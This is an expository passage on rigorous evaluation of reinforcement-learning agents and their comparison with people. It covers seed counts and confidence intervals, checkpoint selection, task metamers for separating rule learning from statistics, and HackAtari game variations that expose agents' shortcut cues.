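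Psychlab adjusts the difficulty to the agent or person. Each trial comes from the current level, the next level up, or a random level no harder than the current one, with equal probability. The current level goes up when accuracy on trials from the next level reaches 75%, and down when accuracy at the current level falls below 50%. This also introduces the task gradually to an agent in training. Once learning is turned off, it is simpler to run the same number of trials at every level and plot accuracy against difficulty.

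### Seeds, images and people

Each of these scores needs an interval to show its uncertainty, and the interval's width depends on what the experimenter counts as one independent observation. In *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning*, Patterson, Neumann and colleagues (2023) compare a training method to a subspecies of rat and each agent it produces to one animal. A thousand maze runs by one rat would measure that rat precisely but reveal little about the subspecies.

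The right unit of analysis therefore depends on the claim. The experimenter can count trials for a claim about one trained agent on one set of images. A claim about the training method needs several seeds, and a claim about images in general needs many images. For a claim about human performance, the unit is a person.

Suppose three seeds score 88%, 90% and 92% on new images. The mean is 90 and the standard deviation is 2. If scores follow a normal distribution, the 95% interval is

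mean ± *t* × standard deviation / √*n*

where *n* is the number of seeds and *t* is a multiplier that allows for having estimated the standard deviation from so few of them. For three seeds, *t* is 4.303, so the interval is 90 ± 4.303 × 2/√3, or about 90 ± 5. With ten seeds and the same standard deviation, *t* is 2.262 and the interval shrinks to ±1.4.

If each of the three seeds ran 1,000 trials and the experimenter treated all 3,000 trials as independent observations, the interval would be only about ±1. That would be far too narrow for a claim about the training method, because most of the uncertainty comes from having trained only three agents.

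The bootstrap is a common alternative that doesn't assume a normal distribution. A computer draws *n* scores at random from the *n* seeds, allowing repeats, and takes their mean. It does this thousands of times and reports the range that contains the middle 95% of the means. Patterson and colleagues recommend it as the default, but it needs more than three seeds. With three seeds, the chance that all three draws pick the lowest score is 1 in 27, or 3.7%. That is more than the 2.5% that the interval cuts off at each end, so the interval in the example would run from the lowest score, 88, to the highest, 92. If scores vary symmetrically around the true mean, an interval from the lowest of three seeds to the highest misses it a quarter of the time.

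More seeds also help reveal rare failures. Patterson and colleagues trained DQN, a widely used reinforcement-learning algorithm, on a simple environment where about 5% of runs went very badly. The chance that ten runs include none of these is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. In one such sample of ten, four of the intervals they computed missed the true mean. They needed about 20 runs for accurate bootstrap intervals and 30 for a good estimate of the mean.

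One response to such failures is the interquartile mean, which discards the top and bottom quarters of the runs and averages the rest. Patterson and colleagues think it works best across a collection of environments, where a few trivial or impossible games could dominate the average. In a transfer test, it could hide agents that memorise their training images. If two agents out of ten do this and the other eight learn the rule, the interquartile mean may leave out both memorisers, whereas a plot with one point per seed would show them.

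In *CRAX*, Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues (2026) found that adding seeds narrowed intervals a lot up to five seeds and only a little after that. They chose ten for most of their experiments. Detecting small differences between training methods can take far more. *What Broke & Why* (2026) calculates that if scores have a standard deviation of 5 points between seeds, detecting a 5-point difference between two methods takes 16 seeds per method, a 3-point difference takes 44, and a 2-point difference takes about 99.

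*Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2021) shows that a single figure can be misleading. It draws small sets of runs from a pool of 100 and recalculates the median normalised score for each set. Medians that earlier papers had published from 5 to 20 runs were severe overestimates or underestimates. The paper recommends reporting intervals and, when the intervals for two methods overlap, calculating an interval for the difference between the methods.

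A transfer test needs fewer seeds to measure a drop in score than to measure the average score itself, because it compares each agent with itself. Suppose three agents score 96%, 92% and 88% on training images and 93%, 89% and 86% on new ones. The interval for the average training score is about ±10 points. The drops are 3, 3 and 2 points, so their average is 2.7, with an interval of ±1.4. Three seeds are still too few to rule out an occasional agent with a much larger drop.

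*Temporal-Causal Inference for Reinforcement Learning via Automata Learning* (2026) uses a weaker form of pairing to compare different agents. Each variant has 50 seeds, and seeds with the same number start from the same state of the random number generator. The paper averages the 50 paired differences and computes an interval for the mean from 50,000 bootstrap samples.

The choice of test images adds error to the accuracy estimate, as the choice of seeds does. Suppose accuracy has a standard deviation of 2 points between seeds and 10 points between images, and the experimenter tests three seeds on the same 20 images. If the two sources of variation add up, the standard error is √(2²/3 + 10²/20), or about 2.5 points. Training seven more agents would reduce it only to 2.3. Testing the original three on 200 images would reduce it to 1.4 and would probably take much less computation.

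### Choosing a checkpoint without using the test images

Training produces a series of checkpoints (saved copies of the agent's weights), and the experimenter has to choose one to test. The choice matters because performance can fluctuate even late in training. In *Temporal-Causal Inference for Reinforcement Learning via Automata Learning*, a typical DQN agent's score had a standard deviation of 5 to 21 points over its last 20 checkpoints, depending on the variant and the task, while the paper's method fluctuated by less than 1 point. The paper averages each agent's scores over its last checkpoints to reduce this noise.

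Choosing the checkpoint with the best score on the held-out images makes this noise look like transfer. If the score fluctuates around a constant level with a standard deviation of 5 points, and the fluctuations are independent and normally distributed, the best of 20 checkpoints will score about 9 points above that level on average.

Faulkner and colleagues avoided this by choosing checkpoints at the peak of training reward and tuning their agents' settings only on the training tasks. A peak training score is partly luck, so the experimenter can run the chosen checkpoint on fresh episodes under training conditions and use that score instead.

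Choosing a checkpoint by its training reward can also select one that has overfitted. To guard against this, the experimenter can set aside a third group of images for choosing checkpoints and settings, and save the test images for one final run.

The more an experimenter tunes an agent using its score on a held-out set, the more that score tends to overstate the agent's accuracy on new images. Suppose the experimenter tries 50 versions, all with a true accuracy of 80% on new images. Each version gets 400 independent trials, so its score has a standard error of 2 points. The highest of the 50 scores will be about 84.5%, but that version will fall back to 80% on fresh images.

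Some of the improvement from tuning may be real but apply only to the held-out images. For example, the experimenter might choose settings that make the agent stricter about what counts as a match, which helps if the held-out set contains many lookalikes. Similarly, if the experimenter adjusts the agent until it can handle a held-out memory load of 64 items, a test at 64 is no longer much of a test of extrapolation. Testing on a new load and an unused set of images solves both problems, and reporting how many versions of the agent were tried helps readers judge how much selection took place.

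### What makes a human comparison fair

Psychlab's shared monitor, where people turn their gaze with a mouse, is a good model for matching what people and agents see. Leibo and colleagues also matched the resolution. They tested the UNREAL agent, which received 84 × 84 pixel images, on finding the gap in a small ring. A person did the same task at 640 × 640 and again at 84 × 84. Even at the lower resolution, the person could handle smaller rings than the agent, so the images contained useful information that the agent wasn't using. If the person had done the task only at the higher resolution, the missing pixels could have explained the whole difference.

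Instructions are harder to match between people and agents. A person can be told the rule in one sentence, but Psychlab's agents, like monkeys, have to learn it from reward. Monkeys may train for months and people for about an hour, so Leibo and colleagues warn that slow learning processes could affect the monkeys' results but not the people's. The same concern applies to agents. A sensible compromise is to explain the task to people, let them practise with feedback until their scores level off, and report how much practice they had.

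To measure a human generalisation gap, the experimenter also has to let people practise on the training images first. If people have seen neither set before, the "training" images are as new to them as the held-out ones. Their two scores then show whether one set is harder, but not how well people transfer what they have learned.

People and agents should also have the same time limits and memory loads. Psychlab measures response times in steps of the game, which runs at 60 steps per second for people. The same person's times would differ at 30 steps per second, so Leibo and colleagues compare only the general pattern of response times. Speed can also affect total reward, because each episode in their experiments lasted three minutes and someone who answered slowly completed fewer trials. Reporting accuracy per trial as well as total reward helps show whether a low total came from slow answers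 or wrong ones.

The human data behind these comparisons are often limited. In Leibo and colleagues' experiments, they came from one expert observer, who was also a co-author. The results reproduced well-known findings about human vision, which is some evidence that the tasks work properly, but data from one person can't show how much people vary.

The suite's human averages are also weak evidence, because their standard errors describe variation between the few episodes at each level, not between people. The suite does include human scores on the held-out levels, but people scored perfectly in visuomotor mapping, so those scores can't show whether one image set is moderately harder than the other. Testing people at a higher load, where they start to make mistakes, would be more informative.

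Human scores on the new images matter because people learn more slowly when images are alike. In one online experiment, people learned by trial and error which of three keys went with each picture. Some blocks used pictures of different things from one category, such as broccoli, celery and a potato. Others used different pictures of the same kind of thing, such as broccoli. Average accuracy was 78% with pictures of different things and 66% with similar ones, compared with 33% for guessing. The effect was larger when people had to learn six pictures at once instead of three. Based on models of the results, similar images seemed to interfere with gradual learning from reward but leave working memory largely unaffected.

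Lookalike images can therefore raise an agent's human-normalised score even if the agent hasn't improved. Suppose an agent scores 70% on two image sets and guessing gives 50%. If people score 90% on the first set, the agent's normalised score is 50. If people score only 80% on the second set because its images are more alike, the normalised score rises to 67.

The experiment also shows why a reported human average should say who it includes. Of the 88 people who started, 19 did not complete the task and another 10 scored below 40%, which left 59 for the analysis. It is reasonable to exclude people who ignored an online task, but these exclusions also remove some who tried and failed to learn. Comparing the remaining people with every seed of an agent would be unfair to the agent, while comparing them with only its successful seeds would hide how often training fails. It is safest to report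 the averages for both people and the agent with and without exclusions.

### When the agent does a simpler task

Comparing an agent with people on accuracy alone can leave out how much time and exploration the task took. In *Boosting Reinforcement Learning in 3D Visuospatial Tasks Through Human-Informed Curriculum Design*, Solbach and Tsotsos (2025) simulated a same/different task that people had done in a real room. Two solid objects made of blocks stand 1.2 metres apart, sometimes at different orientations, and the observer can move around before deciding whether the objects have the same shape. People were right 93.8% of the time, but on average they took 47.5 seconds, walked 16.6 metres and looked at more than 90 points.

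In *Deep Reinforcement Learning's Struggle with Visuospatial Reasoning* (2025), Solbach and Tsotsos report that people seemed to have correct strategies from the first trial and then became more efficient but not more accurate. None of the agents learned the task when they could move freely, so Solbach and Tsotsos also made versions in which the agent only chose among a fixed set of viewpoints and which object to face. An agent trained by reward on a random mixture of trials scored 94.1% with 6 viewpoints but stayed near 50% with 12 or more.

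A curriculum, which introduces easier cases before harder ones, helped the agents learn. When the researchers ordered it by intuition, agents learned with up to 24 viewpoints. Ordering it by how accurate people had been also let agents reach 78.6% accuracy with 48 viewpoints, but they still failed with 72 or 96.

With 12 viewpoints and the human-based curriculum, agents scored 98.1%. If guessing counts as zero, that gives a human-normalised score of 110. But this score compares performance on two different tasks, because the person walked freely around a room while the agent chose from 24 possible views. The averages also leave out training runs in which the agent failed to learn, so they don't measure how reliable the training was.

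The agents also used a different strategy from people. People often looked at one object and then the other, which required them to remember the first. The agents found viewpoints that showed both objects clearly at once, so they could compare them without relying on memory. The best agent with 12 viewpoints chose one location for 44.5% of its views. This is a legitimate way to earn the reward, but it means the task no longer tests memory. An experimenter could prevent this by placing a wall between the objects.

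The agents' failures show how much knowledge and skill people already had before the first trial. They aren't evidence of what large pretrained models can do, because these agents were small networks that learned from reward.

### Comparing patterns as well as totals

A general objection to comparing agents with people is that people have looked at objects all their lives and already know what "same" means, while many agents start from random weights. An agent that scores lower than people may have learned the rule but lack visual experience, and one that scores higher may have had millions of practice trials.

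This objection matters less when the question is whether a trained agent can do a job as well as a person, because we can compare their scores directly, wherever their abilities came from. It is much stronger against claims about how quickly the two learn or whether they use the same strategy.

Sikarwar and Zhang (2023), in *Decoding the Enigma*, compare people and networks by whether their accuracy changes in the same way as conditions change. Their benchmark, WorM, contains ten working-memory tasks, with human results taken from earlier studies. They trained recurrent networks and transformers on correct answers instead of reward. They advise caution with absolute scores because people and networks differ in visual experience, sense of time, how they learn, how their neurons work and how much they can remember.

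In a task that required tracking several moving markers, people and recurrent networks became less accurate as the number of markers grew, while a small transformer at first became more accurate. When recalling patterns in order, people and recurrent networks remembered the beginning and end of a list better than the middle.

To put a number on these comparisons, Sikarwar and Zhang fit a straight line to accuracy across conditions and calculate

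slope difference = |(model slope − human slope) / human slope|

The score is 0 when the agent's slope is identical to the human slope. A flat line and a slope twice as steep as the human one both score 1, so a graph is needed to tell them apart. The score also becomes unstable when people's accuracy hardly changes, because the human slope in the denominator is then close to zero.

Numerical scores can reveal a worse match with people than the graphs suggest. The networks showed an advantage at the beginning of a list, as people do, but most had a slope difference above 3, meaning that their slopes differed from the human slope by more than three times its size.

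Trends also disappear when a task is too easy. In change detection, the networks scored 100% however many objects they had to remember. When Sikarwar and Zhang replaced the blank delay with random visual noise, a small LSTM that had solved the original task failed to learn the new version. Even the display during the delay needs to match the one people saw if their results are to serve as a comparison.

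Psychlab gives examples in which scores and response patterns support opposite conclusions about whether an agent performs a task as people do. In visual search, both UNREAL and the human observer were almost always right. But when the target differed from the other items only in its combination of colour and orientation, the person took longer as the number of items grew, while UNREAL's response time stayed the same. They were therefore probably searching in different ways.

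In another task, the observer had to find circular structure in a field of paired dots. UNREAL had lower visual acuity than the person on the ring test, but their accuracy curves on this task were similar. Both reached 75% accuracy when about half of the pattern was intact, and both failed when each pair had one black dot and one white one. A program can generate any number of these patterns, so the agent is unlikely to have memorised them. Using dot patterns also reduces the advantage that people get from recognising everyday objects.

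Comparing patterns only partly removes the effect of experience, because experience often helps more in some conditions than in others. A lifetime of seeing kettles may help someone remember a photograph of a kettle but not a patch of noise, so a person's drop in score from photographs to noise partly reflects that experience. Changing the load within one image set is safer, though the broccoli experiment shows that the effect of load can depend on how alike the images are.

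An agent can also find the same tasks hard as people do while using a different strategy. Solbach and Tsotsos found that their agents struggled most with the lessons on which people were also less accurate, even though the agents avoided using memory and people relied on it. Those lessons were also the first to use the hardest objects, which could explain the agents' difficulty. For a memory agent, it is more revealing to compare errors on which the rival policies should differ, such as false alarms on lookalikes as the list grows.

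## Keeping the image statistics and removing the rule

An experimenter can also reverse the usual transfer test by keeping the image statistics and removing the rule. An agent that relied on the rule should then lose its advantage, while one that relied on the statistics should do about as well as before.

### Why new examples may not be enough

Suppose an agent uncovers tiles on a grid, looking for red ones, and the red tiles always form a rectangle. The agent could learn that rule, or it could learn only that red tiles tend to sit next to other red tiles and run in straight lines. These regularities follow from the rule, so every new rectangle has them. An agent that has learned only the regularities can therefore do well on boards it has never seen, and testing it on more held-out boards from the same program won't show that it hasn't learned the rule.

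*Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (2025) gives a more recent example, from puzzles in which one coloured grid turns into another. Language models had to produce the new grid and state the rule. Gemini, for instance, produced a correct grid but stated a rule the puzzle's designer had not intended.

Holding out whole rules makes the test harder. *LLMs model how humans induce logically structured rules* (2025) tuned a language model on people's answers for 92 of 112 rules and tested it on the other 20. The model can't rely on statistics specific to one training rule to predict answers for the held-out rules, but it can still use statistics that many of the rules share.

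In *Disentangling Abstraction from Statistical Pattern Matching in Human and Machine Learning*, Kumar, Dasgupta and colleagues (2023) instead built a matched control for each rule and called it a task metamer. A task metamer has nearly the same statistics as the original task, but a different process generates it. The term comes from colour vision, where metamers are lights that look the same but contain different mixtures of wavelengths.

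### Making boards without the rule

In their game, the player sees a 7 × 7 grid with one red tile showing and the other 48 covered. Each click uncovers a red or blue tile, and the game ends when the player has found all the red ones. Agents received a reward of 1 for each red tile, 10 for the last one, and −1 for each blue tile. Uncovered tiles stay visible, so the game requires little memory.

Eight rules each generated a set of boards. Under the copy rule, the same 3 × 3 pattern appears twice. Under the symmetry rule, the red tiles mirror each other across a row or column. Under the connected rule, they form a closed loop, and under the tree rule, they branch without filling a 2 × 2 block. The other rules produce rectangles, pyramids, crosses and zigzags.

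For each rule, Kumar and colleagues trained a small network to reproduce a whole board from a copy with one tile masked. The network typically reached an accuracy of 95–99%.

They then used Gibbs sampling, a way to draw a complete board from a network that predicts one tile at a time. The computer first colours every tile red or blue at random. It then masks one tile and uses the network to estimate, from the other 48, the probability that this tile is red. If the estimate is 0.8, the computer colours the tile red with 80% probability. One sweep does this once for every tile, in random order. After 20 sweeps, or 980 updates, the board usually resembles the training boards.

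A board with only two tiles shows how this can remove a rule. Suppose the tiles must match. A network that had learned the rule perfectly would always give the masked tile the other tile's colour, so every finished board would obey the rule. If the network gave the matching colour a probability of only 90%, one board in ten would break it. On a board of 49 tiles, if each tile had even a 1% independent chance of breaking the rule, about 39% of boards would contain at least one violation.

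The method therefore depends on the network learning the rule imperfectly. A better network might produce boards that obey the rule, and those boards would be useless as controls. Generative models can learn some rules, and *The two clocks and the innovation window* (2026) studies when they do, using parity as its main example. The experimenter should always count how many of the control boards obey the rule.

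Kumar and colleagues compared three statistics between each rule's boards and its metamers:

- The first-order statistic is how many more red tiles than blue ones a board has.
- The second-order statistic is the number of neighbouring pairs that match in colour minus the number that don't.
- The third-order statistic does the same for triples, each made up of a tile, its neighbour and its neighbour's neighbour.

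They found no significant differences except in the second- and third-order statistics for pyramid and symmetry.

### How people and agents did

Kumar and colleagues trained separate agents on each rule's boards and on each set of metamers, for two million episodes, and tested them on held-out boards of the same kind. The agents used an LSTM, like the one Wang and colleagues trained on Harlow's task. The degrees of freedom in the published statistical tests imply 240 agents, or 15 in each of 16 conditions. The study also had 800 people, 50 per condition, read a short prompt and play 24 of the test boards without training.

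Kumar and colleagues scored players by the number of blue tiles they uncovered and compared them with a heuristic that picks covered tiles at random from those next to a known red tile. They ran the heuristic 1,000 times on each board and calculated how many standard deviations each player's score was above or below the heuristic's average. This adjusts for boards that are easy because they contain many red tiles.

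Across all eight rules, people did better on rule boards than on metamers (*t*(798) = 13.8), while agents did slightly better on metamers (*t*(238) = 4.9). The interaction between player type and board type was also significant (*F*(1, 1036) = 889), and *p* was below 0.001 in all three tests.

People also beat the agents on rule boards (*t* = 13.2). The agents' small lead on metamers wasn't significant (*p* = 0.34), although the paper's introduction describes it as significant. The results for individual rules, from tables in the 2022 preprint by Kumar, Dasgupta and colleagues, are more mixed than the averages.

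| Rule | People did better on | Agents did better on | Better on rule boards | Better on metamers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy | Rule boards | Metamers | People | Agents |
| Symmetry | No clear difference | Metamers | No clear difference | Agents |
| Rectangle | Rule boards | Rule boards | People | Agents |
| Connected | Rule boards | Metamers | People | Agents |
| Tree | Rule boards | No clear difference | Agents | Agents |
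| Pyramid | Rule boards | Metamers | People | Agents |
| Cross | Rule boards | Rule boards | No clear difference | People |
| Zigzag | Rule boards | No clear difference | People | Agents |

The agents did better on metamers for only four of the eight rules. According to the paper's text, people beat agents on the rule boards for seven rules, but the table shows five.

The interaction is more consistent, with people gaining more than agents did from every rule except cross. That is decent evidence about these rules, but a claim about rules in general rests on only eight observations. If each rule were equally likely to favor people or agents, at least seven of the eight would agree about 7% of the time.

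On a partly uncovered symmetric board, the agent tended to choose a tile that had to be blue by symmetry, while most people chose one that had to be red. On a copy board, half the people chose a tile that the copy rule guaranteed was red, while the agent chose no tile near the second pattern. Kumar and colleagues took these examples from rules with especially large differences, so the examples don't show how common such mistakes were.

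The most direct evidence of what the agents learned comes from tests on boards they hadn't trained on. For some rules, agents trained only on rule boards did at least as well on metamers as on new boards that followed that rule. Kumar and colleagues also trained an agent on a mixture of all eight rules, and for seven of them it did at least as well on the metamers as on the rule boards. If these agents had relied heavily on the rules, they should have done worse on the metamers, which break those rules, unless the metamers were easier for some other reason.

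### Whether the metamers are a fair control

The metamers might well be easier for networks because they differ from the rule boards in whatever a small network failed to learn, and the agents are small networks too. Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that the generating network may have put statistics into the metamers that agents learn more easily than people do. They also found that an agent trained on zigzag metamers did well on all the other metamers. They attribute this to the statistics of the zigzag boards, but it could also mean that all the generating networks left similar patterns in the metamers.

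Research on vision and hearing gives this worry some support. *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks* describes metamers, which are images and sounds made to produce the same activity in a network as a natural image or sound. People often couldn't recognise them at all. But the metamers that were hard for people also tended to be hard for other networks, so a network's quirks can be specific to that network and might not help an agent with a different design.

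An earlier version of the experiment partly avoids the problem. Kumar, Dasgupta and colleagues (2020), in *Meta-Learning of Structured Task Distributions in Humans and Machines*, used boards with chains, trees and loops, and tested 25 people on each kind of board. People did significantly better on control boards that happened to follow the rules than on the other control boards, while agents did not. All the control boards came from the same generating network, so its quirks are a less likely explanation for the difference. The boards that followed the rules may still have differed in other ways, for example by having simpler shapes.

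The three checks on the boards' statistics are also fairly weak, because they cover only tiles that are close together, while symmetry and copy can relate tiles that are far apart. A metamer could match the original on all three and still differ in how often tiles four steps apart have the same colour. An agent could use that regularity without learning the rule. *Neural Networks Learn Statistics of Increasing Complexity* (2024) suggests that this matters more as training continues. Early in training, networks did well on artificial data that matched only the low-order statistics of their training data, but they lost this ability later as they came to depend on higher-order statistics.

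A difference can also matter without being statistically significant. In *Using natural language and program abstractions to instill human inductive biases in machines* (Kumar, Correa and colleagues, 2022), the original 4 × 4 boards had an average of 8.4 red tiles and the controls had 7.4. The difference wasn't significant (*p* = 0.12), but it was almost half a standard deviation. A better test would be to set the largest acceptable difference in advance and check that the confidence interval for the actual difference lies within that limit.

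The human results have a different weakness. People already know what rectangles and crosses are, and this prior knowledge may explain their advantage on rule boards. In the 2020 experiment, people improved over the session, and improved more on the rule boards, which is some evidence of learning. A stronger design would give people and agents the same practice. *Curriculum unlearning in humans and neural networks* (2026) did this by training each network on the exact sequence of 240 trials that one participant had seen. The networks learned the rule before its exceptions, as people did. When the trials had no special order, the networks took a median of 48 trials to pass 60% accuracy on items that followed the rule and 144 on the exceptions.

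Szabo (2025) found that some participants in a learning experiment picked up abstract structure while others relied on surface familiarity. Average human performance on rule boards may therefore reflect a mix of strategies.

Kumar and colleagues write in their summary for general readers that the findings "confirm" a difference between human abstraction and networks' pattern matching. In the introduction they call the evidence preliminary, which seems more accurate. The experiment gives good reason to doubt that these agents had learned the copy or symmetry rule, but much less reason to think that networks in general tend to learn statistics rather than rules.

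### Other networks and later work

Kumar and colleagues repeated the 2023 experiment with three other designs: an LSTM with an external memory, a transformer, and a network that computes the similarity between every pair of tiles. Each did better on metamers on average (*t* = 5.1, 8.9 and 3.5) and for six of the eight rules, though not always the same six. For the connected rule, all three did much better on the rule boards, whereas the original LSTM had done better on metamers. Whether an agent does better on rule boards than on metamers therefore seems to depend on the combination of rule and network.

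How well an agent does on each kind of board also depends on its training. In the 4 × 4 experiment, people made the original boards. Each participant coloured one masked tile so that the board looked as if a very simple rule had generated it, and the result went to the next participant. This is Gibbs sampling with people in place of the network. A network trained on the 500 most common boards then generated the controls. An ordinary agent trained on the original boards did better on the controls, whereas people did better on the original boards.

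Kumar, Correa and colleagues then trained agents to play while also predicting a numerical summary of people's written descriptions of each board. Like people, these agents did better on the human boards than on the controls. They also did worse on the controls than the ordinary agent did. Training with automatically generated lists of the red tiles' positions did not have this effect. So the controls aren't always easier for this kind of network, although the human boards were made by people and did not follow a known rule.

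Other studies also find that networks can favour abstract structure under the right conditions:

- *Relational Constraints On Neural Networks Reproduce Human Biases towards Abstract Geometric Regularity* (2023) reports that a network restricted to learning relations reproduced people's preference for regular shapes. On one of the two tasks, this also required training on geometric features.
- Campbell, Kumar and colleagues (2024), in *Human-Like Geometric Abstraction in Large Pre-trained Neural Networks*, found more human-like processing of geometry in large pretrained models.
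- In *The dynamic interplay between in-context and in-weight learning*, networks came to prefer rule-like tasks because of the statistics of their training data.

No one seems to have published a direct reply to the 2023 experiment, and no study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have reused its metamers. One later paper, *Exploration–Exploitation Mechanisms in Recurrent Neural Networks and Human Learners*, cites the experiment as a warning that networks can behave like people without learning abstract rules.

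Researchers still use matched comparisons. *AI Learning and Conceptual Transfer in the Game of Hidden Rules* (2026) keeps a rule's structure, rather than removing the rule, and changes whether it applies to shape or colour. It found no significant difference in 29 of 30 comparisons, which covered ten pairs of rules and three measures of learning by reward. *ConceptARC at Scale* (2026) compares only puzzles that look alike when it measures whether a model's internal activity groups them by the action their rule requires.

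### A proposal for visual memory tasks

The designs below are untested proposals for adapting the method to a visual memory task. The simplest keeps each episode's timing and correct answers but takes the images from another episode. The images keep their frequencies and order, so the chance that one image follows another doesn't change, but earlier images no longer determine the correct response.

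A similar control exists for language models. *Technical Manual for Toolkit for Confidence-Corpus Consistency, Corpus Absorption and Rule Learning* (2026) describes training models on false arithmetic. One rule adds 18 to a sum when the first number is at least as large as the second, and 9 otherwise. The control shuffles the rule's answers across the additions. A model can't work out the control's answers to new additions from the ones it has seen, so its score on them shows how well a model can do by chance and memory alone.

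In the memory task, an agent trained on the mismatched images should do no better than guessing on fresh episodes. If it does better, the timing or the order of the answers must contain a cue. Unlike removing suspected cues one at a time, this test can reveal a shortcut the experimenter hasn't thought of. It shows only that the shortcut exists, though, because an agent trained on the original task might not use it.

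Images can't help the agent here, so this control doesn't measure how quickly it could memorise them, but a second control can. For example, in the same/different task with 20 images, half the trials show the first image again. The experimenter gives each image a fixed partner by shuffling the set, then replaces the second image in every trial with that image's partner. A trial that showed a kettle twice might now show a kettle and then a boot, and the correct answer is still "yes".

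Every image still appears equally often in each position. In the original task, the first image appears again half the time, and each of the other 19 follows it about 2.6% of the time. The control keeps these frequencies, but the image that follows half the time is the first image's assigned partner, and the other 19 include the first image itself. The agent can still score 100%, but only by memorising 20 arbitrary pairings. An agent that applied the original rule would score about 47%.

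The partners can look different, such as a kettle and a boot, or alike, such as two similar kettles. Comparing how quickly agents learn the original and both controls should help distinguish the four policies.

| Policy | Same image | Lookalike partners | Unlike partners |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lookup table | Slow | Slow | Slow |
| Similarity rule | Fast | Fast | Slow |
| Timing shortcut | Fast | Fast | Fast |
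| Task rule | Fast | Slow | Slow |

For example, if agents need 20,000 trials to reach 90% accuracy on the original task and 100,000 on each control, they probably didn't learn the original by memorising pairs or using a loose similarity rule. If they need about 100,000 trials on all three tasks, memorisation is the better explanation. These numbers are invented, and real agents will probably fall between these two cases.

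The experimenter should train separate agents on each version, ideally starting from the same sets of random weights, and then test them on new images with learning switched off. Agents trained on the original task may transfer, but those trained on partners should fall to 50%, because they could not have learned from training which new images go together. A higher score would be another sign of a timing shortcut.

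Learning speed also depends on what the agent starts with. An agent that retrieves memories by similarity, or one with a good pretrained encoder, may learn the original task quickly because identical images already have nearly identical codes. The lookalike version matters most for these agents, if the encoder can tell the partners apart. If it can't, even an agent that has learned the task rule will treat them as the same image, and its results will look like those of an agent using a similarity rule.

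## Removing or contradicting the cues an agent may use

The controls just described require training new agents. An experimenter who suspects that an existing agent relies on a particular cue can also test that agent by changing the task so that the cue is absent or indicates the wrong answer, while the rule stays the same. An agent that applies the rule should perform about as well as before.

Many changes to a task also make it harder. If an agent trained on a slow game fails on a faster one, it may have relied on a shortcut, or it may play properly but not at that speed. The experimenter can reduce this ambiguity by making the task easier instead. If people then score as well as before or better, while the agent's score collapses, greater difficulty probably doesn't explain the agent's failure.

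### The Pong agent and the opponent's paddle

Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues (2025) applied this idea to Atari games in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*. Researchers have trained agents on these games for over a decade. The team's software, HackAtari, offers more than 224 variations of over 33 games. They didn't have the games' source code, so HackAtari overwrites values in the console's memory while a game runs.

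In Pong, two players move paddles up and down to return a ball. The program moves the opponent's paddle to follow the ball, so the paddle's height is a good guide to the ball's height. Earlier work found that agents rely on this cue, as their scores fell when experimenters hid the opponent or changed how it moved. Maps of the image regions that most affect the agent's choices don't reveal this reliance, because they highlight the ball and both paddles, as they might for an agent that tracks the ball.

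In the LazyEnemy variation of Pong, the opponent's paddle stays still whenever the ball is travelling towards the agent. The ball moves as usual, so the change doesn't hurt an agent that tracks the ball. Scores run from −21 to 21. An agent trained with DQN fell from 19 to −15, and one trained with PPO, another standard algorithm, fell from 18 to −15. A random agent scores about −20.6, so both agents had lost most of their skill.

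The shortcut isn't inevitable. An agent trained with IMPALA, an algorithm designed for training on many machines, fell only from 9 to 6. Two other PPO agents, which received masked images without the background, fell from 18 and 19 to 12. At least one of these two agents had a fifth of the usual training, which may have contributed to the difference.

### Fifteen games with people as the reference

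To check that the variations were easier, Delfosse and colleagues recruited people online and gave each person one of 15 games, each with one variation. Everyone practised the original for 10 to 15 minutes, played it for a score for another 15 minutes, and then played the variation for 15 minutes. The final dataset includes 128 of the 160 people who finished, according to the study's description, but the main results mention 134. Either figure gives eight or nine people per game.

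People's average scores rose on 13 games and fell on Bank Heist and Ms. Pac-Man. The agents played the variations with no further training, and most of their scores dropped sharply. IMPALA held up best among the agents that learned from ordinary pixels, but it still lost more than half its score on 10 of the 15 games. The table gives raw scores for six of them, before and after the change.

| Game | Change | People | DQN | IMPALA |
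|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | Opponent stays still as the ball approaches the agent | −15.2 → −12.2 | 19 → −15 | 9 → 6 |
| Freeway | All cars stand still | 17.7 → 35.8 | 27 → 0 | 33 → 35 |
| Kangaroo | No monkeys or falling coconuts | 460 → 2,431 | 9,669 → 19 | 6,244 → 0 |
| Breakout | Paddle and ball turn red | 8.4 → 10.3 | 123 → 4 | 303 → 76 |
| Ms. Pac-Man | Different maze | 997 → 674 | 4,232 → 602 | 3,652 → 631 |
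| Bank Heist | Police cars constantly chase the player, and robberies pay more | 269 → 242 | 1,064 → 0 | 388 → 0 |

In Freeway, the most striking case, the player has to get a chicken across a road. This should be trivial with the cars stopped, and people doubled their score, but the DQN agent never got across.

The size of a drop depends on the formula. Delfosse and colleagues subtract the score of a random agent, because a variation can change how many points random play earns:

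change = [(new score − new random) − (old score − old random)] / |old score − old random|

Measuring change as a percentage can make a small change look large when the starting score is low. In Pong, people went from 5.4 points above random play to 8.4, a 55% improvement. The DQN agent lost 86% but still finished 5.6 points above random, not far below the people. The 95% intervals for the two human averages overlap widely (−18 to −10 and −17 to −6). These data give no sign that LazyEnemy is harder for people, but they don't show that people play it much better than the agent. In Breakout, IMPALA lost three quarters of its score but still earned about seven times as many points as people.

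Recalculating IMPALA's changes from the published scores also gives ten losses of more than half. One of them is Bowling, where IMPALA's raw score rose from 45 to 62 but the result counts as a loss because random play scored 90 in that variation. Even without Bowling, IMPALA had losses of more than half in nine of the 15 games.

The two games on which people did worse don't support the argument from easier tasks. In Ms. Pac-Man, the new maze may have made the routes people had learned less useful, or people may have been tired, as Delfosse and colleagues suggest. In Bank Heist, the extra police plausibly make the game harder. The agents' performance fell far more than people's in both games, but greater difficulty could explain part of that.

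Delfosse and colleagues also tested agents that received information about objects, such as their positions, instead of ordinary pixels. Colour changes had little effect on these agents. In Boxing, for example, turning the player red cut the ordinary PPO agent's score from 99 to −1, while an agent that received only masks of the objects stayed at 96. Most changes to gameplay still caused large drops. The most robust of these agents, which chose its actions with decision trees, lost less than 30% on nine of the 15 games.

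### Other explanations for a collapse

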